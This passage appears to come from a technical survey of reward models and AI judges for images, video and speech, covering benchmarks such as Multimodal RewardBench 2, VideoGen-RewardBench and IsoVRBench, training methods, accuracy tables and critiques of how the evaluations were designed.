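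In February 2025, the best judges on Multimodal RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%, and most models struggled with reasoning and safety. By March 2026, Wang and colleagues' tables for MSRL listed Gemini 3 Pro at 91.1% on that benchmark and 73.4% on VL-RewardBench. VL-RewardBench still has room to separate strong judges, but Multimodal RewardBench has little left.

Comparisons over time on VL-RewardBench are easy to get wrong because it has two headline measures. As *BaseReward* (2025) explains, overall accuracy counts every item equally, while macro accuracy averages the scores of the task categories so that a large category doesn't dominate. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (January 2025) reported 65.8% overall accuracy and 70.0% macro accuracy for the same 7-billion-parameter discriminative judge, so mixing the two measures could make progress look about four points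 larger or smaller than it is.

A judge can also beat chance on text answers without using the picture if the better answers tend to be more fluent or longer. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by giving an untrained judge a blank grey square or a picture from another item, and its accuracy fell close to chance. But many of their items were image edits, where the responses themselves are pictures, so the test is weaker evidence about text answers.

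### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues at Meta released Multimodal RewardBench 2 in December 2025 to cover outputs that contain images as well as text. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, with outputs from 23 models and agents:

- text-to-image generation;
- image editing, with one to three input images;
- interleaved generation, where the response mixes text and pictures, as in an illustrated guide;
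- multimodal reasoning, where the response solves a visual problem and may include sketches.

For the first three tasks, the team first removed easy pairs. Nine models judged each pair in both orders, and the team discarded any pair on which at least 90% of the 18 verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, who earned $85 an hour, then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, pairs whose average rating was too close to the middle, and pairs where the majority vote was tied. About half of the 5,900 rated pairs remained.

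The reasoning task has correct answers, so annotators checked each response separately. A preferred response had to reach the right answer, and all three annotators had to find its reasoning free of major errors. A rejected response either had the wrong answer or reached the right one by reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
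|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (best open model) | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Agreement between annotators | 95.3% | 96.3% | 95.2% | – | – |

Hu and colleagues compare these scores with "over 90%" for humans, but their selection of pairs widens the gap. They removed pairs on which the models agreed and pairs on which the people disagreed. On an unfiltered sample, people would agree less and judges would probably score higher. The nine filtering models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, which may have given Gemini 3 Pro a slight advantage. The team argues that a varied panel and a high threshold keep such bias small.

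Reasoning was the hardest task for nearly every judge. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which did best on reasoning and worst on text-to-image. Taking the majority vote of nine judgements, rather than using a single judgement, raised the GPT and Gemini models' scores by only about a point.

The benchmark seems to predict how useful a judge is for best-of-N sampling. Hu and colleagues had seven judges pick the best of eight candidates in a knockout, and the quality of the chosen outputs correlated above 0.8 with the judges' benchmark scores. When GPT-5 chose the images, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, a test of how well images match prompts. Li and colleagues' contrary result is a reason for caution. A high correlation is also easier to get when judges differ widely in strength, as these seven did, so the benchmark may not show which of two judges a few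 points apart is better.

### What image judges still get wrong

Judges have most trouble when two images are close in quality. In the text-to-image task, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B show similar gaps. The lower figure is the better guide for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, where all the candidates come from one model.

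Edits are hard to evaluate because the judge has to notice changes to things that should have stayed the same. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests instruction following, visual consistency and visual quality separately, and finds that judges are better at assessing the first than the other two. For example, a judge may recognise that a jacket is now red but miss that the face has changed too. Edits that combine several input images are even harder to judge. In Hu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.5% on these edits, against 74.9% for editing overall. Training on editing preferences raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 57.8% to 67.2% on single-image edits, about level with the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

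Text in images is one of the easier things to judge, at least in edits. Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.6% on text-heavy edits and GPT-5 scored 83.3%, probably because a misspelled sign is plainly wrong. Prompts that depend on world knowledge are harder. On prompts from WISE, a benchmark that tests this knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.2% and GPT-5 scored 66.2%, although the subset has only 111 pairs.

There is less evidence on how well judges catch counting errors. Xu and colleagues list wrong numbers of objects among the common faults of image generators, but Hu and colleagues break their results down by prompt source, so they give no separate figure for these errors.

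The clearest stylistic bias is a preference for answers with pictures. Some pairs in the reasoning task compare an illustrated response with a text-only one. GPT-5 agreed with people on about 88% of these pairs when they preferred the illustrated response and on 39% when they preferred the text-only one. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 points. GPT-4.1 almost always chose the illustrated response. On pairs where both answers were correct but one had faulty reasoning, it scored 93% when the illustrated response had the sound reasoning and 10% when the text-only response did.

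Image reward models have visual biases, which show up when a system repeatedly selects images by the same score. Ma and colleagues started each round from the highest-scoring image of the previous one. With PickScore, the colours became oversaturated and the content drifted from the prompt. Selecting with HPSv3 gave more faithful images, and people preferred its results to ImageReward's in 87% of cases, though the study covered only 100 generated images and the team was testing its own model.

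## How video reward models work and what they miss

A video reward model has to judge everything an image reward model judges, and also how things move. No single frame contains motion, so the model has to relate frames to one another. Developers built several such models from 2024 to 2026, and the best agree with people on about three-quarters of the pairs in the standard benchmarks. But a test from October 2026 suggests that most of these models make little use of frame order.

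### From clip to score

Before a video reward model scores a clip, software picks a small number of frames, usually evenly spaced. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings for nine reward models. From a five-second clip of 81 frames, the models receive between 6 and 48 frames, and six of the nine receive 10 or fewer.

The simplest method runs an image reward model on each frame separately, which is how PickScore handles video. This method can penalise a blurred face but cannot tell whether the frames are in a sensible order. Most newer judges use a vision-language model, which processes all the frames together with the prompt. The model therefore has the information needed to compare frames, but it still has to learn to use that information.

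The spacing of the frames matters too. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that sampling frames at a fixed rate made judgements of motion much better than sampling a fixed number per clip, especially when clips varied in length. A likely reason is that a fixed number distorts speed. Eight frames are a quarter of a second apart in a two-second clip and three-quarters of a second apart in a six-second clip, so the same walk looks three times as fast in the longer clip.

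In the last step, the judge scores the video. Some judges output one overall number. Others score visual quality, motion and text match separately, or answer a list of questions and combine the answers with a formula. Separate scores let a developer decide how much each quality should count.

### VideoReward

Liu and colleagues, many of them at Kuaishou, the company behind the Kling video generator, released VideoReward in January 2025. Earlier preference sets mostly contained short, low-resolution clips, so the team collected new ones. Twelve text-to-video models, dating from June 2023 to September 2024, made 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts. Annotators then compared 182,000 pairs, each with videos from two different models. They chose a winner or a tie on each of three qualities:

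- visual quality, which covers what a still would show, such as clarity, detail and plausible anatomy;
- motion quality, which covers stability, natural movement and whether anything moves much at all;
- text alignment, which covers whether the subjects, actions, style and camera movement match the prompt.

Three annotators judged each pair, and a further reviewer settled disagreements.

The same annotators also rated each video from 1 to 5, which let the team test ratings against pairwise comparisons as training labels. Training on comparisons instead of ratings raised the model's accuracy on motion from 65.6% to 73.5%. The gain was 3.5 points on visual quality and less than a point on text alignment. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often tell two videos apart even when they give both the same rating, which evidently happens most with motion.

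The training loss extends the Bradley-Terry rule to ties, using a formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. If d is video A's score minus video B's, then

P(A wins) = σ(d − ln θ), P(B wins) = σ(−d − ln θ),

and a tie has the remaining probability. The constant θ sets how readily the model expects ties, and the team chose 5, so ln θ is about 1.6. (The paper prints θ on the wrong term for the case where A wins. In the version here, the three probabilities add up to 1.)

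When videos A and B have equal scores, the model gives a tie a 67% chance and each video a 17% chance of winning. If A scores 1.6 higher, its chance of winning rises to 50% and the chance of a tie falls to 46%. If A scores 3 higher, it has an 80% chance of winning, compared with 95% under the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule. The model can therefore reduce its loss on a tied pair by moving the two scores together. Under the ordinary rule, the model often gave tied videos quite different scores. The new loss raised accuracy on visual quality from 52.3% to 60.5% when tied pairs were included, but hardly changed overall accuracy when they were left out.

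VideoReward's backbone is Qwen2-VL-2B, which processes its input in order, so each position can draw only on what came before it. The markers for visual and motion quality come after the video but before the prompt, and the marker for text alignment comes after the prompt. A shared layer turns the model's internal state at each marker into a score, and the overall score is the average of the three after normalisation. In designs that read every score from the final position, the same video can get a different visual-quality score when the prompt changes. Placing the visual-quality marker before the prompt prevents this. Using separate markers also raised motion accuracy from 72.4% to 74.7%, though visual-quality accuracy fell slightly and overall accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

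Under VideoReward's instructions, safety counts as part of visual quality, and a video containing violent, adult or political material should get the lowest possible score. But the team removed every video that annotators had flagged as unsafe, so the model never trained on labelled examples of such material. Developers shouldn't rely on it to penalise harmful videos.

### Breaking the judgement into smaller questions

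VideoReward gives three scores but no reasons for them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, some of whom had also built ImageReward, took a more transparent approach. Their video judge answers 64 yes/no questions, grouped under nine headings that include stability, physics and how well objects keep their shape. The score is a weighted sum of the answers,

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄,

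where each x is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Anyone can read the weights and see which answers lowered a video's score.

The answers and the weights come from separate training steps. Annotators first answered about 2 million such questions on 33,000 videos, 3,000 of which were real footage. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model on a balanced sample of these answers, then used logistic regression to fit the 64 weights to 1,795 human comparisons. That is few comparisons for 64 weights, but separating the steps means that most of the labels are simple factual answers, on which annotators agreed 89% of the time.

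Xu and colleagues also compared VisionReward with image reward models on clips of different lengths. On two-second clips, PickScore was slightly more accurate than VisionReward (75.4% against 74.4%). On six-second clips, VisionReward reached 72.1%, while the best image reward model, HPSv2, reached 62.5%. The team takes this as evidence that longer clips contain motion that frame-by-frame scoring misses. They may well be right, but the six-second videos came from the same three generators that made VisionReward's training videos, so familiarity could explain part of its lead.

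MJ-VIDEO, from Tong and colleagues, varies its weights from video to video, whereas VisionReward's are fixed. The model scores 28 criteria grouped into five aspects: alignment, safety, fineness, coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. One gating layer weights the criteria within each aspect, and another weights the aspects, so coherence might count for more in a sports clip and safety for more in a cartoon. Training starts with annotators' scores for each criterion, then adds their preferences on each aspect, and finally their overall preferences.

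MJ-VIDEO did much better than prompted general-purpose models on its team's own test set, scoring 68.8% to GPT-4o's 54.6%, with half credit for ties. On GenAI-Bench, an outside set of video pairs, it beat an older reward model, VideoScore, by only 1.1 points. One possible weakness is that the weight its gate gives each aspect depends on the video as well as the prompt. Two videos made from the same prompt can therefore be weighted differently, and one might score higher because the gate gives more weight to the aspects it does well on.

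VideoScore, which He and colleagues released in 2024, was trained to predict human ratings. Their 2025 successor, VideoScore2, writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. When Li and colleagues gave VideoScore2 more than 16 frames, it failed to finish on half the clips, repeating a closing tag until it ran out of tokens.

A judge can also write out its reasoning without having checked what it describes. In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) criticise explanations that only justify a score after it has been given, and the way one fault can lower several scores at once. Their method checks before scoring and produces three ratings, each with its own procedure.

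For instruction following, a language model splits the prompt into yes/no requirements and rates the importance of each from 1 to 5. A multimodal model then checks the video against these requirements, and the score is the share it judges the video to meet, weighted by importance. For example, if three requirements have importances of 5, 3 and 2 and the video misses only the last, the score is 0.8. The method then converts this score to a five-point rating.

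To assess world coherence, a vision-language model lists the objects and actions in the video without seeing the prompt, so that it describes what the video shows rather than what the prompt asked for. A second model writes questions about each object or action, such as whether an object keeps its shape. It uses the prompt only to identify deliberate fantasy or stylisation. A third model answers the questions without seeing the prompt. To assess perceptual quality, the checker goes through a fixed list of technical defects such as flicker and blur.

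Running several large models on every video would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues used the procedure to label 29,348 videos and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on the resulting explanations and ratings. On 250 videos rated by experts, the judge's ratings were off by an average of 0.78 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.08 for GPT-5 and 1.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the improvement was in world coherence, though GPT-5 was slightly closer to the experts on instruction following.

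The developers obtained these results on their own benchmark. The trained judge doesn't carry out the checks that were applied to its training examples. It writes an explanation and a rating in a single pass, and a language model wrote most of the explanations in its training data after the scores were fixed. Learning from checked examples may have improved its ratings, but its explanation of a video isn't evidence that it checked that video.

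### GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench

Researchers mostly compare these judges on two sets of human preferences. GenAI-Bench has 1,891 pairs of clips from ten open-source generators. The clips are 2 to 2.5 seconds long and mostly low resolution, and the labels cover only overall quality. (Hu and colleagues used a different test with the same name, which measures how well images match prompts.) Liu and colleagues built VideoGen-RewardBench from newer generators, nine closed and three open. It has 26,457 pairs of clips lasting 4 to 6 seconds, with separate labels for visual quality, motion, text alignment and overall quality.

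The second set is less varied than its size suggests because it has only 4,923 videos and 420 prompts. Each video appears in nearly 11 pairs on average, and the pairs cover almost every combination of two generators for each prompt.

The table gives the accuracies that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, with ties excluded.

| Judge | VideoGen-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 77.5% | 80.5% |
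| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 74.5% | 80.8% |
| VideoReward | 73.2% | 69.9% |
| VisionReward | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| VideoScore2 | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| VideoScore v1 | 61.1% | 70.4% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 57.4% | 71.5% |
| LiFT | 56.8% | 50.7% |

PickScore comes third on GenAI-Bench, ahead of VideoReward, even though it looks at frames one at a time. This suggests that GenAI-Bench probably doesn't measure much motion. PickScore does worse on VideoGen-RewardBench, which has longer clips, as one would expect from Xu and colleagues' results.

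Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Liu and colleagues measured VideoScore at 50.2% on VideoGen-RewardBench, no better than guessing, while both versions of VideoScore in the table score higher. The difference may come from choices such as how many frames to sample and how to combine a judge's scores.

### IsoVRBench changes one thing at a time

Two videos from different generators usually differ in sharpness, motion, content and style at once. If a judge prefers the same video as the annotators, nobody can tell which difference it responded to. Asking annotators to consider only motion doesn't solve this, because the video with better motion is often sharper too.

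Li and colleagues therefore made each pair from a single video, the anchor, by changing one property and keeping the rest as constant as possible. The anchor is the better video by construction, so the pair needs no human label. IsoVRBench has 1,000 pairs for each of eight such changes. The anchors come from Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, an open video generator.

For each change, the table compares the best of the nine reward models with human raters and with two general-purpose models that the team prompted as judges. Ties count as wrong.

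| What changes | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments of the video play in a different order | 60.8% (VideoReward) | 58.9% | 57.1% | 100% |
| A few frames stay on screen in turn, so motion stutters | 71.6% (VideoReward) | 64.7% | 60.8% | 93% |
| The generator makes new motion between fixed frames | 84.7% (VideoReward) | 57.5% | 64.8% | 100% |
| The generator follows a prompt with one detail changed | 78.9% (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 71.4% | 74.2% | 98% |
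| The generator uses 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 80.5% (VideoScore v1) | 77.1% | 73.5% | 84% |
| A weaker generator continues from the same first frame | 76.3% (VideoScore v1.1) | 69.6% | 68.9% | 98% |
| A weaker generator uses the same prompt | 89.6% (PickScore) | 85.5% | 82.6% | 98% |
| A still smaller generator uses the same prompt | 81.6% (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 76.0% | 72.8% | 100% |

VideoReward has the highest average score, 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. No judge is best on every test. PickScore leads on one of the comparisons between generators but scores 45.0% on shuffled segments, where looking at frames separately doesn't help.

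The first two changes are the most tightly controlled because every frame in the altered video comes from the anchor. To shuffle a video, the team cut it into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in its original place. They used the 1,000 anchors with the most movement, since a shuffle would be hard to notice in a video where little moves. For the stuttering version, they kept 8 to 12 frames and held each one until the next was due. Both changes are obvious to people but are among the hardest in the test for the judges.

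Six of the nine reward models score below 50% on shuffled segments, but the lowest figures partly reflect ties, which count as wrong. VisionReward, at 27.7%, gave both versions the same score on about 42% of these pairs and chose correctly on 47.4% of the rest, close to chance. LiFT, at 11.9%, is a more extreme case because it uses only ten distinct scores and gives one of them to 40% of all clips. Counting ties as wrong is reasonable when people see an obvious difference, but leaving them out moves VisionReward from seventh to second place among the reward models on average.

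GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B do no better than VideoReward on the shuffled pairs, so the weakness isn't limited to models trained as video judges. But the two models may be able to do better than this test shows. Each scored one video at a time from eight frames, instead of comparing the two versions side by side, which helped such models a great deal in Jin and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues also tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025.

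### Why more frames help with stutter but not with order

Sparse sampling seems an obvious reason for judges to miss stutter. If a stuttering video freezes on ten frames in turn and the judge samples ten frames, the sample may look almost the same as one from the smooth original. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the number of frames each judge received from 4 to 48, within the limits of its memory and input length.

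More frames helped some judges detect stutter. VideoReward gained 24.6 points between four frames and its best setting, where it reached 82.3%. GPT-4.1 gained 18.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B 16.2.

Going from four frames to the most each judge could take raised accuracy on shuffled segments by an average of 1.5 points across all eleven judges. Only VideoReward improved much, by 16.9 points to 66.1%, while GPT-4.1 lost 6.6 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 6.1. The difference between shuffled and repeated frames makes sense, because a judge can detect the stutter of repeated frames by comparing neighbours. To notice that a diver surfaces before jumping in, it has to connect frames that are seconds apart and know which should come first.

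A small model can learn to recognize when a video's events are out of order. Training on altered pairs raised accuracy on new shuffled videos to between 85% and 90% in a model with the same 2-billion-parameter backbone as VideoReward. Older reward models probably didn't learn this because preference data rarely contain two videos that differ only in the order of events.

### What the older benchmarks measure

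Li and colleagues then checked whether a judge's rank on existing benchmarks predicts its rank on shuffled segments. Rank correlation is +1 when the judges rank in the same order on both tests and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across five published benchmarks, it ranged from −0.15 to +0.37. Two of the five, TemporalBench and TempCompass, were designed to test understanding of time.

GenAI-Bench ranks the nine judges in the same order as one of IsoVRBench's comparisons between a stronger and a weaker generator, so a judge's rank on GenAI-Bench matches how well it separates good generators from poor ones. TempCompass mostly tracks the test that changes one detail in the prompt, with a correlation of +0.80.

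The team also built a predictor that takes no video as input. It uses four-fifths of the pairs to learn which of any two generators usually wins, then picks that generator's video in the remaining fifth. Its picks match people's preferences on 74.1% of GenAI-Bench pairs and 77.4% of VideoGen-RewardBench pairs. Of the nine judges in the table, only the two UnifiedReward models clearly beat it on GenAI-Bench. None clearly beats it on VideoGen-RewardBench, where the best score is 77.5%.

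That is a serious problem for anyone using the benchmarks to choose a judge for training. A perfect judge would usually prefer videos from better generators, but knowing which generators are better doesn't help in training or best-of-N sampling, where every candidate comes from the same generator.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that VideoReward takes this shortcut. On VBench-2.0, a benchmark with videos from four generators, it rates Kling and CogVideo higher than people do, and Sora and HunyuanVideo lower. Li and colleagues say this is because the first two appeared in its training data. The evidence for this explanation is weak. They took their list of familiar generators from VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues describe as a separate test set. The twelve training generators in Liu and colleagues' paper include Kling but not CogVideo, which VideoReward overrates the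 most. Li and colleagues also note that the pattern would appear by chance one time in eight.

With nine judges, a rank correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so a modest real relationship with frame order could easily have gone undetected. VideoGen-RewardBench does seem to measure something about motion, because its ranking correlates at +0.73 with the test of stuttering videos.

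### How far IsoVRBench's results extend

The human scores are based on 45 rated pairs for each change. That is enough to show that people outperform every judge on shuffled segments, where a perfect 45 out of 45 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 92%, still far above any judge's. It isn't enough to show that people outperform the best reward model on the test with fewer denoising steps, where they scored 84% and the model scored 80.5%. Raters also saw eight pairs of identical videos per change and correctly called all 64 ties.

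The edits are artificial. Current generators don't usually put six pieces of a video in the wrong order, so a judge could fail this test and still notice the motion faults they do produce, such as a foot sliding along the ground. VideoReward scored 84.7% on regenerated motion, a subtler and more realistic change, which supports that view. But most of the other judges did much worse on the same change, and people got all 45 pairs right.

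Each test's difficulty also depends on how strong an edit the team chose. When they raised the number of denoising steps from 8 to 16, which makes the damage milder, eight of the nine reward models lost between 7.4 and 14.2 points. An average of 73.3% therefore depends partly on the chosen edit strength, and comparing judges on the same edit is more informative than the percentages themselves.

All the anchors come from one generator, and the weaker substitutes belong to the same Wan family, so the judges have so far been ranked on only one family of videos. Faults in other generators' videos may look different. This limitation is easy to fix because the method can be applied to any generator's output.

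### IsoVRM: training without preference labels

Because the edits determine which video in a pair should win, Li and colleagues could make training data without collecting human preferences. They produced 160,000 pairs, 20,000 for each type of edit, using prompts that don't appear in the benchmark. They trained two models with VideoReward's architecture and backbone and a Bradley-Terry loss with ties. IsoVRM-Q2 started from the plain Qwen2-VL-2B backbone and was trained only on edited pairs. IsoVRM-VR started from the released VideoReward model, which had already been trained on human comparisons.

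| Test | Pairs | VideoReward (human labels) | IsoVRM-Q2 (edited pairs) | IsoVRM-VR (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled segments, new prompts | 1,000 | 60.8% | 84.9% | 89.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

The first row is the least surprising, since both models were tested on the same kinds of edit they were trained on. The rows based on human preferences matter more. A model that learned from no human comparisons comes within two points of VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench, which the VideoReward team labelled itself, and beats it on VBench-2.0. This is a strong result for labels that require nothing beyond generating the videos. On MJ-Bench-Video, IsoVRM-VR's lead over VideoReward is three pairs out of 116.

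Most of what IsoVRM-Q2 learned came from pairs in which one generator made both videos, so it did not simply learn to recognise weaker generators. Three of the eight changes substitute a weaker generator, and when Li and colleagues retrained the model without those three, it lost 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, 1.6 on GenAI-Bench and 0.5 on MJ-Bench-Video. People also preferred the output of a generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to that of one trained with VideoReward.

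Edited pairs can replace a lot of human labelling, but only for faults that someone has thought of and can produce on demand. Holding frames is easy to automate, but an edit that spoils a joke or makes a camera movement feel aimless is much harder to write, and developers would still need people to compare videos for judgements like those. Li and colleagues also did not test IsoVRM on a kind of temporal edit left out of its training, so it may have learned to detect shuffles and stutters without learning much about how events normally unfold.

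## Scoring the quality of speech, sound effects and music

Speech engineers used listening tests to measure quality long before anyone trained a reward model for video. These tests usually produce a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a recording, and many models that score speech are still trained on such ratings. Fewer ratings exist for sound effects and music, so the models that score them rely more on existing models that connect audio with text.

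### Mean opinion scores and the models that predict them

Listeners usually pick a point on a labelled scale. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) uses a scale from 5 for "Excellent, completely natural speech" to 1 for "Bad, completely unnatural speech", and asks listeners to ignore timbre, emotion and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). The same clips could get different scores if listeners also judged prosody.

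Scores from two listening tests are hard to compare even when listeners answer the same question. Different groups of listeners use the scale differently, and *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person's use of it also drifts between sessions. Scores also depend on the other voices in the test. The same synthesiser might average 4.2 among mostly robotic voices and 3.6 among trained actors.

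Ratings can also hide differences that people hear easily. *NaturalSpeech* (2022) reported that earlier synthesisers scored close to human recordings, which averaged 4.52. When listeners compared the two side by side, they clearly preferred the human recordings.

A MOS predictor estimates the score listeners would give a recording. Two common ones are DNSMOS, published in 2021 to evaluate noise-removal software, and UTMOS, a University of Tokyo entry in a 2022 prediction contest. Training typically minimises the squared difference between the predicted score and the listeners' average. That average comes from a particular test, so the model's predictions also reflect how generous that test's listeners were and which kinds of recording they heard.

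### From ratings to preference pairs

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, avoided the problem of differing scales by turning ratings into pairs. They took six MOS datasets, covering synthetic speech, phone calls, singing and speech cleaned of noise, and labelled the recording with the higher MOS in each pair as the winner. They only paired recordings from the same dataset, so a 3.6 from a strict test is never compared with a 4.2 from a lenient one. The resulting benchmark, MOS-RMBench, has about 55,000 training pairs and 9,240 test pairs, 3,000 of them from a dataset that the judges never trained on.

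The team then trained three kinds of judge from the base model Qwen2-Audio. The scalar judge takes one recording and outputs a number. The semi-scalar judge first describes the recording's noise, distortion, continuity and naturalness, then outputs a number. The generative judge takes two recordings, compares them in writing on the same four qualities, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions and comparisons that the last two judges were trained to imitate.

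| Judge | All test pairs | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 80.0% | 77.7% |
| Scalar, squared error | 75.8% | 72.2% |
| Semi-scalar, Bradley-Terry loss | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| Semi-scalar, squared error | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Generative, imitation only | 74.6% | 69.2% |
| Generative, with GRPO | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Generative, with DAPO (a variant of GRPO) | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 69.3% | 65.6% |
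| UTMOS | 68.2% | 60.8% |

The Bradley-Terry loss beats squared error for both kinds of judge that output a number. This makes sense because squared error requires one model to reproduce the scales of several different tests, while the Bradley-Terry loss only requires it to order recordings within a test. The predictor UTMOS does worse on unfamiliar material. It scored 86.7% on BVCC, a dataset of voices from past speech synthesis challenges, and between 61% and 73% on the other five datasets.

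The scalar judge's lead over the generative ones is less certain. Cao and colleagues count ties as wrong, which is likely to lower the accuracy of a judge that scores from 1 to 10 more than that of a scalar judge.

All the judges do poorly when two recordings are close in quality, and even the best got at least 40% of the pairs with the smallest MOS differences wrong. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the labels are unreliable. If eight listeners rate each recording and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.5. When the true difference is 0.25, the label will be wrong about 31% of the time.

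To help with close pairs, Cao and colleagues changed the reward used to train the generative judge. With Δ as the MOS difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the judge's usual reward for a correct or wrong verdict changes by

½(1 + cos πΔ) if the verdict is correct, and ½(−1 + cos πΔ) if it is wrong.

A correct verdict earns an extra point on a nearly equal pair and nothing extra on a very unequal one. The extra penalty for a wrong verdict is the reverse, zero on a nearly equal pair and one point on a very unequal one. Training on this reward with GRPO raised accuracy on pairs at most half a point apart from 57.4% to 60.7% on the noise-removal dataset and from 57.2% to 58.9% on the unseen dataset, which is still not much better than guessing.

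Cao and colleagues also conclude that judges do worse on synthetic speech than on human speech, but their results don't fully support this. BVCC contains speech from 187 synthesis and voice-conversion systems, yet the best judge scores higher on it (85.7%) than on any other dataset. The same judge scores 76.8% on SOMOS, where all the synthesisers share one vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform. The score may be lower because the systems in SOMOS are closer in quality.

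### SpeechJudge and naturalness

Zhang and colleagues trained SpeechJudge on direct comparisons between recordings. Six text-to-speech models produced the recordings in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. For each of the 99,000 pairs, two annotators marked whether each recording read its text correctly and which one sounded more natural, and a third joined if they disagreed. The team estimates the market value of the annotation at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per judgement.

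Fewer than half of the pairs reached the final training set. Removing ties left 79,000. The team then found that annotators tend to reject a recording with garbled words regardless of how its voice sounds, so they kept only pairs whose two recordings had similar word error rates. That left 44,000, of which 42,000 went into training and 1,000 into a test set containing only pairs on which the annotators agreed.

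Existing measures did poorly on that test, even though people had found these pairs easy to agree on.

| Judge | Accuracy on SpeechJudge's test |
|---|---|
| UTMOS | 53.7% |
| DNSMOS | 57.9% |
| Word error rate (lower wins) | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o Audio, prompted | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 69.1% |
| SpeechJudge, Bradley-Terry version | 72.7% |
| SpeechJudge, generative version | 77.2% |
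| SpeechJudge, generative, majority of 10 verdicts | 79.4% |

Fake-speech detectors did even worse. One scored 38.3% when the recording it rated less fake counted as its choice for the more natural one. Reversing its choices would give 61.7%, better than either MOS predictor. The cues detectors use to identify synthetic speech evidently differ from those that make speech sound unnatural to listeners.

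The generative version starts from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and is trained in two stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash first assessed each training pair for intonation, rhythm, articulation and overall naturalness. In the first stage, the judge learned to imitate Gemini's written assessments for pairs where Gemini's verdict matched the human label. The second stage used the pairs Gemini got wrong, and the judge received a reward of +1 for matching the human label and −1 otherwise.

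With the same base model and data, the judge that writes a verdict beat the one that gives a single number by 4.5 points, the reverse of Cao and colleagues' result. The two studies used different base models, labels and training methods, so neither shows that one kind of judge is better for speech in general. SpeechJudge's remaining errors often involve a trade-off, such as choosing between a clean but robotic reading and a slightly noisy but lively one.

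Zhang and colleagues also used the judge to train a small text-to-speech model. In side-by-side listening, its naturalness improved by 0.25 points, compared with 0.16 when they trained it directly on the human-labelled pairs. The margins of error, 0.09 and 0.08, are too wide to tell which method worked better.

### GSRM and the evidence in vowels

Meta's *GSRM* rates whole conversations, averaging nearly 50 seconds in the training set. Listeners scored 6,579 synthetic dialogues on how human they sounded and on six narrower criteria, such as pacing, intonation and whether the emotion suited the words. The team kept another 490 dialogues from a different speech model to test GSRM on unfamiliar voices.

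Prompted models did badly on these dialogues. On the first set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the listeners' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.13 when the model received only text describing the pitch, loudness and timing of the speech. The team concluded that Gemini's weakness was in detecting these details in audio, since it could make some use of them as text.

They therefore built GSRM's training examples from acoustic measurements, in four steps:

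1. Software locates every vowel in the recording, because vowels carry most of the melody of speech.
2. It measures each vowel's pitch, loudness and length, along with how the pitch and loudness change, and sorts the values into levels from "very low" to "very high".
3. GPT-4o reads the measurements with the transcript and notes strengths and problems in each utterance, such as a flat vowel in a word that needed emphasis.
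4. GPT-4o then sees the human ratings and writes an explanation that leads from the notes to those ratings.

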